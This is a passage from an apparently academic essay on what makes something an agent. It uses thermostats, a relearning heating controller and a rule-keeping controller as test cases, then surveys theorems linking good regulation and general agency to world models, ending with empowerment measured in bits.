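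Silverstein says that a shmagent, something without the constitutive features of agency, would not really resemble an agent, and compares it to a version of chess with no board and no pieces. At best it would be what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without any view about which ones to act on. The hospital robot that corrects its own breaches but never assesses its rules seems to be a counterexample. It lacks normative self-government, so on Korsgaard's account it is presumably a shmagent, yet it models the hospital, plans routes and delivers parcels. Whether to call it an agent seems to depend on where we choose to set the threshold for agency.

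Walden reports the charge, which fits this case, that constitutivists use a thin notion of agency when they argue that nobody can avoid being an agent, and a thick one when they derive principles from it. Millgram goes further and compares theories of action to styles of programming. Structured programming was an invention, and it would be crazy to argue about whether programs must have that structure by metaphysical necessity. For Millgram, acting on principles could likewise be one good design for controlling behaviour, with others still to be invented. Walden does not accept that agency therefore has no nature, and likens it to art, whose nature people continue to contest. On either view, it would be rash to include the capacity for assessment in the definition of every possible agent. It is safer to treat that capacity as the mark of one especially interesting kind of agent.

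### Where analysis stops

Conceptually, prescriptive coherence requires a system to treat breaches of its rules as errors. Storing rules that cause its behaviour is not enough. A system with several rules also needs some of what assessment provides, since no list of priorities covers every conflict between them. The system does not need to have written its rules or to have always followed them.

Analysis cannot show whether anything meets the condition, and Kant doubted that experience could show it even for human beings. He thought it "absolutely impossible" to establish with complete certainty a single case in which someone acted from duty alone. However hard people examine themselves, they cannot rule out that a hidden impulse of self-love was the real cause. A definition of agency need not require so pure a motive, but the same difficulty applies to any condition that depends on why a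 system did something as well as on what it did.

Engineers can test whether a rule affects the hospital robot's behaviour by copying the robot, deleting the rule from one copy, and running both copies through the same night. No one could do this with Kant's honest man. If only the altered copy enters the ward, the rule kept the other one out. To show that a system keeps or revises its rules for reasons, engineers would have to vary the reasons one at a time, over many nights, and check whether its rules changed to match. Even then, a simpler mechanism might explain the results, and they would need a further trial to exclude it.

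## Test cases: why a thermostat is not an agent

Philosophers and engineers often discuss the thermostat because it is about the simplest machine that senses something, acts on what it senses and keeps to a target. Take one that switches the heating on when the room falls below 19.5 °C, switches it off when the room rises above 20.5 °C, and changes nothing in between. On the weak readings, it has epistemic access, because its state indicates how warm the room is and can be wrong, for example when someone holds a candle near it. It has causal efficacy, because the heating would have stayed off if the thermostat had been in a different state. Its behaviour also fits the rule "keep the room near 20 °C". It does slightly more than fit the rule, because turning the dial to 15 °C changes what it does, which is enough to pass the counterfactual test for adherence.

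The strong reading of causal efficacy doesn't exclude the thermostat either. A thermostat steers towards a result, runs the heating longer to make up for an open window, and does this without anyone's help. If it is not an agent, the reason must lie in how it models the world or how it relates to its rule.

### Reversing the heater

Suppose that in winter the room loses half a degree every ten minutes, and that running the heater for ten minutes adds $b=1.5$ degrees. Write $u$ for the thermostat's output, which is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Then the temperature after each ten minutes is

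$$T_{t+1}=T_t-0.5+b\,u_t$$

The room starts at 19.0, and the thermostat switches the heater on. After twenty minutes the room reaches 21.0 and the thermostat switches the heater off. By the end of the hour the room has drifted back to 19.0. Suppose an engineer then rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room, which makes $b=-1.5$. At 19.0 the thermostat switches the unit on, as before. The room falls to 17.0, which is below 19.5, so the thermostat keeps the unit running, however cold the room becomes.

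A different controller keeps an estimate of $b$ in memory. Each time it has run the unit for ten minutes, it replaces the estimate with what it has just observed,

$$\hat b=T_{t+1}-T_t+0.5$$

and then picks whichever output it predicts will bring the room closer to 20. With the reversed unit it also begins by switching on, because it expects to reach 20.0. The room drops to 17.0 instead, the estimate changes from 1.5 to −1.5, and the controller switches the unit off.

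| Minutes | Thermostat, normal heater | Thermostat, reversed heater | Relearning controller, reversed heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 20.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 19.5 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| 60 | 19.0 | 7.0 | 14.5 |

(A real room would cool more slowly as it approached the temperature outside.) The relearning controller can't warm a room with a unit that only cools, but it stops making the room colder. In summer, when the room gains half a degree every ten minutes, it runs the unit when the room is too warm and holds the temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. The thermostat leaves the unit off on a hot day because it turns the unit on only when the room is cold.

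The relearning controller also has weaknesses. If somebody opens a window during its ten-minute heater test, it will attribute the draught's cooling to the heater. Once it has learned in winter that "on" cools the room, it never switches the unit on again, so it won't detect that the engineer has fixed the wiring unless it also runs occasional trials. And if the heater took an hour to warm up, the controller would estimate that the heater had no effect, because its equation doesn't account for a delay.

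### Purpose as feedback

The account of purpose most favourable to treating a thermostat as purposeful is in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), although the essay never mentions thermostats and its example of a purposeful machine is a target-seeking torpedo. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, connects the essay with Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition, and holds that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. This means that the system's remaining distance from its goal must control what it does next in a way that reduces that distance.

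Rosenblueth and colleagues do not call every machine purposeful. They say that a clock moves in an orderly way but towards no particular final condition, and that a gun has no goal of its own because someone can equally well fire it at random. They deliberately ignore what is inside the system and look only at how its output relates to its input, so their definition is behavioural rather than structural.

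The reversed heater makes it hard to use this account to show that the thermostat has a purpose. After the rewiring, the thermostat's response to cold makes the room colder, so the feedback is positive and the behaviour is no longer purposeful. The thermostat itself has not changed, so the purpose must have belonged to the whole circuit of thermostat, heater and room. The essay's classification of behaviour also supports this conclusion. It counts behaviour as passive when an object merely controls energy that remains outside it, as a soaring bird does, and a thermostat without its heater seems to fit that description.

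Rosenblueth and colleagues rank purposeful behaviour that involves prediction above the rest. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. But predicting where a target will go is different from knowing what one's own output does. A torpedo that could predict a ship's course perfectly would still turn away from the ship if its rudder were connected backwards.

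### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

The computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a thermostat can legitimately be credited with beliefs, and admits to doing so partly to provoke. McCarthy's thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy holds that the beliefs ascribed to a machine should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly as circumstances change, and make its behaviour look like a rational way of reaching its goals. They should also be as few as possible, which rules out ascribing any to a stone.

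The better argument in McCarthy's paper comes from the heating in his own house. It was too hot upstairs because a valve had stuck and a controller's command to shut off the hot water had failed. The problem had raised the question of whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or another wrongly believed that the water was cold, but neither did. The system could not detect that its command had failed, and McCarthy wanted one that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. Such a system would be much closer to the relearning controller than to an ordinary thermostat.

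John Searle rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs. He is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good answers in Chinese by following instructions for matching characters. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He said his objection to thermostat beliefs was simpler than an argument. The study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. In his view, people talk as if a thermostat perceived the temperature because tools extend human purposes, but those purposes still belong to people. He added that if thermostats have beliefs, so do light switches, and a science of the mind can no longer distinguish minds from everything else.

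McCarthy answered in a draft called *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He wrote that we should ascribe belief to a system only where that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, which rules out light switches. In his view, telling a child that a candle will "fool" the thermostat properly uses ideas the child already has. He compared including thermostats among believers to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but a good system covers those cases.

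McCarthy's comparison with numbers assumes that a single theory of belief applies to thermostats and people, just as the same arithmetic applies to zero and the other numbers. McCarthy doesn't establish this, and Searle denies it. Searle's starting point isn't decisive either, because he would need to say what the thermostat lacks before anyone could check whether a more complicated machine lacks it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that his later claims about intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about things) go beyond what the original argument directly supports. Someone could hold that a sophisticated robot had a dog's beliefs and desires without understanding any language.

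### Dennett's richer thermostat

Dennett set out an early version of the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he applies it to clams, chess computers and thermostats, then considers how to stop it applying to everything. A lectern, for example, behaves just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. But this description doesn't help predict its behaviour, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do.

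A thermostat is a better candidate for having beliefs than a lectern, but Dennett calls it as "degenerate" a case as could hold anyone's attention. It has no concept of heat or of boilers. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we can say at most that it believes some quantity is too high or too low, and that this quantity is a temperature because of where the thermostat was installed.

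Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye to spot shivering occupants, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and makes the system harder to use for another job. Eventually it would work properly only as a controller for a house's heating. Dennett says that if its environment then changed, its internal state would change too, so that it kept working effectively.

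The relearning controller has a little of this, since it responds to one kind of change. But its few lines of code aren't specific to rooms. They could regulate a water tank just as well, and could relearn the effect of a pump connected backwards. Dennett's improvements therefore include both sensitivity to change and richness of connection to the world, and a system can have one without the other.

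Dennett also insists that the success of the strategy is an objective fact. He imagines Martian physicists who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers in ordering 500 shares. They would miss something real unless they saw that any number of other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should have made this a requirement. Under Bennett's "unity condition", ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that have nothing else in common.

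Bennett's example is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A simple link between one stimulus and one movement covers every case, so we don't need to say that the creature wants food. No such link covers an animal that gets food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. The common feature of those episodes is that the animal does something likely to bring it food.

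The thermostat clearly fails the condition, because "whenever it is colder than 19.5 °C, the contact closes" covers everything it does in the cold, whether or not the room gets any warmer. The relearning controller does slightly better. Over a year with one rewiring, it sometimes switches the unit on when the room is cold and sometimes when it is hot. No single stimulus accounts for both, but "it does what it predicts will bring the room towards 20" does. Bennett adds that the condition depends only on how complex the behaviour is, not on whether an animal or an artefact produces it. So the thermostat fails because its behaviour is too simple, and a more complicated thermostat could overcome this. An embodied account of agency would not need that reason to exclude it.

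### Meaning for the maker and meaning for the machine

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a more precise version of Searle's complaint that a tool's purposes are really its owner's. A common kind of thermostat contains a strip of two metals, which bends as the temperature falls and closes a switch. The bend indicates that the room is cold and also turns on the heating. Dretske asks whether it turns on the heating *because* it indicates cold. In one way it does, since the manufacturer wanted something that indicated cold and connected the strip to the switch for that reason. What the strip indicates therefore explains the wiring only through what the manufacturer knew, and has no causal role within the thermostat itself.

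Dretske separates the cause that triggers a piece of behaviour from the cause that set the system up to respond in that way. A falling temperature triggers the thermostat, but the manufacturer set it up. In an animal, learning can do the setting up. Suppose a rat has an internal state that indicates a certain smell, and food has followed whenever the rat went towards that smell. The rewards strengthen the link between the state and the movement because the state indicates the smell that goes with food. The state's meaning has therefore helped to give the state control over the rat's movements, without a designer. Dretske thought that a state's meaning belongs to the system in a way that explains its behaviour only when the state has gained control like this.

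By this standard, the relearning controller is closer to the rat than to the thermostat. After the engineer has reversed the heater, a cold reading leads the controller to choose "off". It learned this connection from what happened the last time it switched the unit on, rather than getting it from a designer. A designer did write the procedure for updating the estimate, but that does not disqualify the controller, just as it did not disqualify the hospital robot that reviewed its own rules.

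A less welcome consequence of Dretske's view is that it groups instinct with the thermostat. If a moth dives away from a bat because natural selection wired its ear to its wings, selection explains why there are moths built like that. But on his view, it doesn't give the meaning of the moth's internal states any role in explaining what this particular moth does.

### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

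The reversed heater is an instance of a general test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition excludes things that succeed only by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not adapt to a wider one.

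Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses to go right,

$$P(\text{cheese})=0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Now make the ice so treacherous that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chose, with the two probabilities for slipping exchanged. Choosing right now gives

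$$P(\text{cheese})=0.25\times 0.9+0.75\times 0.1=0.30$$

so a mouse that has had time to notice will start choosing left. This is the same change as reversing the heater, and the mouse passes.

Kenton and colleagues also use such changes to identify an agent's goals. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means. If it still adapts to changes in where the cheese is likely to be after they have removed every further effect of getting the cheese, the cheese matters to it for its own sake. As a further check, the experimenters can remove all effects of the mouse's choice. The mouse should then stop responding to any of these changes, because its choice can no longer achieve anything. The same check works on the relearning controller if the experimenters modify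 it to compare predicted temperatures and then disconnect it from the heater. Both outputs then lead to the same predicted temperature, so the comparison no longer favours either one.

Two algorithms provably identify which variables are decisions and which are goals from the data of such experiments, given strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change, and the experimenters must have some way of making the agents aware of each change. Under weaker assumptions, the method can still find decisions, but it may also misclassify other variables as decisions.

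A thermostat fails this test on its own, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it passes if one includes the process that created it. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to turn it on when the room was hot, so the designers and thermostat together would have acted differently. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program generally isn't, because it no longer adapts after training. They take this to show that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

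This seems right about where the thermostat's apparent purpose comes from, but it doesn't make the thermostat an agent. A chair and its carpenter also pass the test together, because the carpenter would have made a different chair for people with longer legs. In both cases, only the humans model the consequences. The counterfactual is also about the past. If the manufacturer went bankrupt twenty years ago, it is still true that its engineers would have built the thermostat differently for a different heater, but nobody will adapt the thermostat if the heater changes tonight.

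So whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on which system one is asking about and when the change happens. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues similarly say that agency is relative to the variables in one's model. A man whose sprinkler has broken has no agency in a model that contains only his sprinkler and his lawn, even though he can still walk around the garden. They also rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which gives the thermostat a low degree of agency rather than none. In *Discovering Agents*, which some of the same researchers worked on, the thermostat by itself is not an agent. The two verdicts are consistent if the thermostat gets some credit for having two outputs and affecting the room, but none for adapting.

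However, an engineer could easily fake adaptation to a single change by adding a relay to the ordinary thermostat that swaps "on" and "off" whenever the temperature has moved the wrong way for ten minutes. This thermostat would cope with the reversed heater about as well as the relearning controller does, but it would have no model of the heater. A more informative test uses many different changes, such as a weaker heater, a delay, or a second heater in the next room. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts and how many kinds of change it can handle. Tricks like the relay become less practical as the range of changes grows, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives proofs that systems which cope with enough changes must have learned a causal model.

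### A controller that keeps rules

The relearning controller has a model of what its output does, which the thermostat lacks, but it has no rules beyond its target. Suppose the wiring is normal again and engineers add two rules. The controller must not heat between five and seven in the evening, when electricity is expensive, and it must not let the room fall below 16 °C, because a baby sleeps there. Without heating, the room will lose six degrees over those two hours, so the controller heats it to 22 °C by five and lets it cool to 16 °C by seven.

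One evening, colder weather makes the room lose 0.6 degrees every ten minutes instead of 0.5. By twenty to seven the room has already cooled to 16.0. The controller has to break one rule or the other, and since its instructions put the baby first, it heats the room for ten minutes. It then records a breach of the peak-hours rule, finds that its estimate of the heat loss was too low, and corrects it. The next evening it starts heating at twenty past four instead of twenty to five, reaches 23.6 by five o'clock, and gets through to seven without heating again.

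The record of the breach matters only because the controller uses it. If deleting the log left the next evening's schedule unchanged, the controller would merely be adhering to its rules. It meets the requirement for self-correction because it changes whatever led to the breach. However, it doesn't assess its rules. It put the baby's room first because its code specified that priority, and it would still put that room first if the family had moved the baby to another one and forgotten to update the settings.

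The thermostat fails the test because it can register errors in the room's temperature but not in its own conduct. It responds when the room is at 15 °C, but if the heater runs backwards, it has no state that could indicate that its own action is wrong. The relearning controller can detect that its way of reaching the target doesn't work. The rule-keeping controller can also detect that it has done something its rules forbid.

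| | Epistemic access | Causal efficacy | Prescriptive coherence | Adapts to a reversed heater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that blocks a pipe | None | Weak | Conforms at most | No |
| Thermostat | Weak | Controls the temperature while the wiring is normal | Adheres to its setting | No |
| Thermostat with its designers | Strong, in the designers | Strong | Strong, in the designers | Yes, if they know before they build it |
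| Relearning controller | Strong but narrow | Strong | Adheres to its target | Yes, after ten bad minutes |
| Rule-keeping controller | Strong but narrow | Strong | Corrects its breaches, but can't assess its rules | Yes |

### Whether the rule-keeping controller is an agent

If correcting one's own breaches of a rule is enough for self-binding, the rule-keeping controller meets all three conditions and is an agent. Many people will find it hard to accept that a plastic box with a memory chip is an agent. The obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to make the definition stricter, which can be done in at least three places.

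Requiring agents to assess their rules as well as follow them would exclude the controller. It would also exclude most animals and probably infants, which is another reason not to require assessment of every agent.

Dretske's condition does no better. The controller arguably satisfies it, because its responses to the cold depend on what it has learned, but the moth that dives away from bats by instinct doesn't. Anyone looking for a stricter definition would be dissatisfied with one that admits the controller and excludes the moth.

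The most promising requirement is richness, which Dennett and Bennett both have in mind. The controller could regulate a water tank without any change to its code, and it can affect the world in only one way. A dog can affect it in thousands of ways, and nobody could connect its brain to a train instead of a body. Requiring a rich connection to the world would exclude the controller and keep the dog, and perhaps the moth. But the richness of a system's model has nothing to do with rules, so prescriptive coherence would no longer be what separates the dog from the controller. Richness is also a matter of degree. Someone could add Dennett's eye, then the ear, then the geography, and no single addition would obviously make the controller an agent. If it would be one by the end, then artificial controllers of this kind can be agents, and the dispute is only about how elaborate they have to be.

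It seems better to accept that the rule-keeping controller is an agent of a very minimal sort. Much of the resistance to this probably comes from things people associate with agents, such as feelings or a claim to be treated well, which are not part of the three conditions. The definition still excludes lamps, storms and ordinary thermostats, so it is stricter than definitions that count everything with an effect as an agent.

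### What test cases can settle

A test case can refute a definition only if people are surer of the verdict than of the definition. Not everyone is that sure about the ordinary thermostat. Searle treats its lack of beliefs as a fact that any theory must start from, while McCarthy holds that it does have beliefs, at the trivial end of a useful scale. Describing the same thermostat again won't change either man's mind, because each would only repeat his intuition.

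Test cases are more useful in pairs that differ in one respect. The thermostat and the relearning controller keep a room at much the same temperature all winter, so anyone who counts only one of them as an agent must be relying on what happens when the heater changes, not on how well they control the temperature. If McCarthy and Searle changed the heater and watched both machines, they could agree on every reading even if they described the machines differently.

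Comparing the pairs shows that the relearning controller has a capacity the thermostat lacks, and that a dog has far more of it than the controller, but no observation of the three will show how much of it an agent needs. That threshold depends partly on what the word "agent" is used for. An engineer who wants to know which machines will find a way round an obstacle has reason to set it low, while a court deciding whom to hold responsible has reason to set it much higher.

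## What theorems show about control and world models

The forecasting program whose output nobody reads has a model but no control. It is less clear whether anything can have control without a model. If nothing can, then anything with causal efficacy also has epistemic access, and the structural definition needs only two conditions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that models are unnecessary because the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. Others have tried to prove that success requires a model, but they mean different things by "model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term for learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and one can view even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as containing an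 implicit world model.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to disturbances in order to keep some outcome steady, as a heating controller responds to the weather. Conant and Ashby count it as good if it makes the outcome $Z$ as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

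$$H(Z)=-\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z)$$

This is zero when the same outcome always occurs. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and the mappings are deterministic. The theorem states that the simplest of the optimal regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, this regulator is a coarse-grained copy in which each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator, though several may share the same one.

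The proof relies on the fact that randomness never helps. If a controller sometimes chooses full heat and sometimes half heat on frosty days, and these produce different temperatures, it could make the outcomes more concentrated, and so lower their entropy, by always choosing the response that produces whichever of the two temperatures is more common overall. An optimal controller therefore never mixes responses in this way. It might still alternate between responses that produce the same temperature, but that is needless complexity. The simplest optimal controller has one fixed response to each kind of weather, and this assignment of responses to weather is its "model".

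That is a very weak sense of the word. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl et al., 2025) points out that the theorem doesn't even cover good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) objects that the assignment could be constant. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20 °C in all weathers, the best controller always does nothing, and its "model" of the weather has a single state. Predictability is also a poor measure of success, since if a heater kept a nursery at a constant 45 °C, the temperature would have zero entropy. And because the theorem assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge, it can't show that a regulator has states that could be wrong, which even the weak reading of epistemic access requires.

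### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo and colleagues drop the assumption of perfect knowledge and replace copying with belief. They treat only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. Their agent acts according to its internal state and updates that state in response to sensor input. An observer chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. This definition covers both a thermostat regulating a room's temperature and an animal regulating its own.

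When the agent is in state $x$, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$:

$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in R\}$$

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these attributed beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof uses the fact that the pair never leaves $R$, so $R$ always pairs the environment's next state with the agent's next state. Someone who started with the attributed belief and knew the action and the new sensor reading would therefore only have to consider states in the next attributed belief.

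For example, at the ten-minute readings, the thermostat with the normal heater has its heating on when the room is at 19.0 or 20.0 degrees, and off when it is at 21.0, 20.5, 20.0 or 19.5. The cycle never leaves these six combinations of heating state and temperature, so they can serve as $R$. So while the heating is on, an observer can credit the thermostat with believing that the room is at 19.0 or 20.0. When a reading of 21.0 switches the heating off, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21.0, but the thermostat's "off" state only narrows the temperature to four values. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting.

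The attributed beliefs can also be false, because an observer may interpret a system as modelling an environment other than its actual one. If the heater cools the room instead of warming it, the thermostat is still on when the room has fallen to 17.0, and the old interpretation still attributes to it the belief that the room is at 19.0 or 20.0. This still satisfies the weak reading of epistemic access.

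But the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state and achieves its goal by existing, so the belief attributed to it is that everything is in $R$, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes with each clue. They do not offer a measure of how far a system is from being trivial. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion from their own theorem that designers should always start by building a model.

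This result can't show that causal efficacy gives a system epistemic access. Epistemic access requires states that vary with the surroundings, and a doorstop has none, even when it successfully holds a door. The theorem also fits instrumentalism better than realism. Virgo and colleagues hold that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. They see their work as part of an effort to formalise Dennett's intentional stance.

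### Robust decisions and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* uses a much stronger sense of "model". In its theorem, a decision maker sees some of an environment's variables and chooses an option whose payoff depends on variables that influence one another. An experimenter makes local changes to the environment, such as fixing one variable or adding noise to another, and tells the decision maker what has changed. Suppose the decision maker chooses optimally after every such change and every random mixture of them. Then, for almost all tasks in which the environment matters to the choice, those choices determine which of the variables relevant to the payoff cause which, and with what probabilities.

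The paper's example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has already had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To keep sorting them well, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof recovers this knowledge by finding the points at which her decisions change. Suppose she labels a patient "high risk" when illness is more likely than not, and that a proportion $p$ of the patients on her usual ward are ill. Someone tells her that the next patient comes with probability $q$ from a group in which everyone is ill, and otherwise from her usual ward. The chance of illness is then

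$$q+(1-q)\,p$$

If she switches to "high risk" as $q$ passes 0.375, then $0.375+0.625\,p=0.5$, so $p=0.2$. We can therefore infer $p$ from her decisions, even though she never stated it. Changes to other variables reveal causal direction. For example, a doctor who knows that the disease causes the cough won't conclude that a drug has cured anyone if it only suppresses coughing.

When a decision maker is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may lack weak causal links. The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff fluctuates but not its average. Choices that maximise the average payoff cannot reveal such a variable.

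The more serious restriction here is that the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a doctor's diagnosis, which doesn't change who is ill. The theorem therefore links modelling to good judgement rather than to control, although the paper predicts that the result will extend to decisions that do change the environment. The theorem also requires good decisions after changes to every variable in the environment, which no actual doctor could manage.

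### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues do treat actions that change the environment. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of what each action leads to are fixed. The agent sees the whole state and, given a goal, chooses an action without randomness. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, or a set of alternatives such as "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Their only assumption about the agent's ability is that, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

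Let $p$ now be the probability that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. The theorem is that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate $\hat p$ whose error satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a hospital robot keeps meeting a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 when pushed. Before its next ten pushes, the robot must go left to bet that the door will open at most $r$ times, or right to bet that it will open more than $r$ times. Its goal is to win the bet, so an optimal robot chooses the more likely result. For $r=2$, "at most" has a probability of 0.38, so it goes right. For $r=3$, the probability is 0.65, so it goes left. We can infer from the switch at three out of ten that the door opens about 30% of the time. A less competent robot might switch a little early or late,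 which is why the error bound depends on $\delta$.

For a transition with probability 0.3, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | Succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent | Succeeds at least 10% as often as the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

So even an agent that usually fails must encode a good model if the guarantee covers long enough goals. But that model can miss rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the better agent's maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not encode that the transition can happen.

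Richens and colleagues also prove an exception: if an agent pursues only results in the next step, its policy can be optimal without placing any useful limit on the probabilities. For example, if one door opens more often than another, an agent that wants a door open now should push that one, whether the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8.

They also tested a version of their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

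*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. The proof now requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that decided every either-or bet by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent and would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model.

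Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can satisfy the goals in the proof by choosing its first move correctly and then moving at random, so it can succeed without finding out that it has. But the result depends on defining goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such a world doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

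"Model" here means a set of transition probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent has such a model, not that it uses the model to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain a world model in this sense, just as a planner would. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent has epistemic access in the strong sense, which requires using its model to compare possible acts. Researchers would have to look inside the agent for evidence of that use, as some have done with trained networks.

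As the doorstop shows, success at a single task does not require a model, but success at a wide range of goals with several steps requires the agent to encode a lot of information about how its actions change the world. A spider that builds excellent webs and does nothing else falls outside the theorem because its range of goals is too narrow, however many steps a web takes. Epistemic access therefore has to remain a separate condition for simple agents, even if general agents have it almost automatically. Brooks seems to be right about simple machines. If "model" means encoded information of this kind, he seems to be wrong about very general ones, at least in the kind of environment that these theorems describe.

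### Measuring control in bits

One can also measure causal efficacy without mentioning models. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the channel capacity from a system's actions to its later observations. Channel capacity comes from communication theory, where it is the largest amount of information that a sender can get through a noisy line. Here the system's actions are the messages and the world is the line:

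$$\text{Empowerment}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;O)=\max_{p(a)}\left[H(O)-H(O\mid A)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action, or a sequence of actions, and $O$ is what the system observes afterwards. The difference $H(O)-H(O\mid A)$ is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation.

Take the mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right and then sees where it is. On a dry floor the action settles the observation, so its empowerment is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. On ice it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it chooses each direction equally often, which is the best case here, $H(O)$ is still 1 bit, but some uncertainty remains even when the action is known:

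$$H(O\mid A)=-0.75\log_2 0.75-0.25\log_2 0.25\approx 0.81$$

The mouse's empowerment is therefore about 0.19 bits, and it would be zero if the mouse slipped half the time. Empowerment also depends on the number of moves. On a longer dry row, two moves can take the mouse two squares left, two squares right or back to where it started, which gives $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits.

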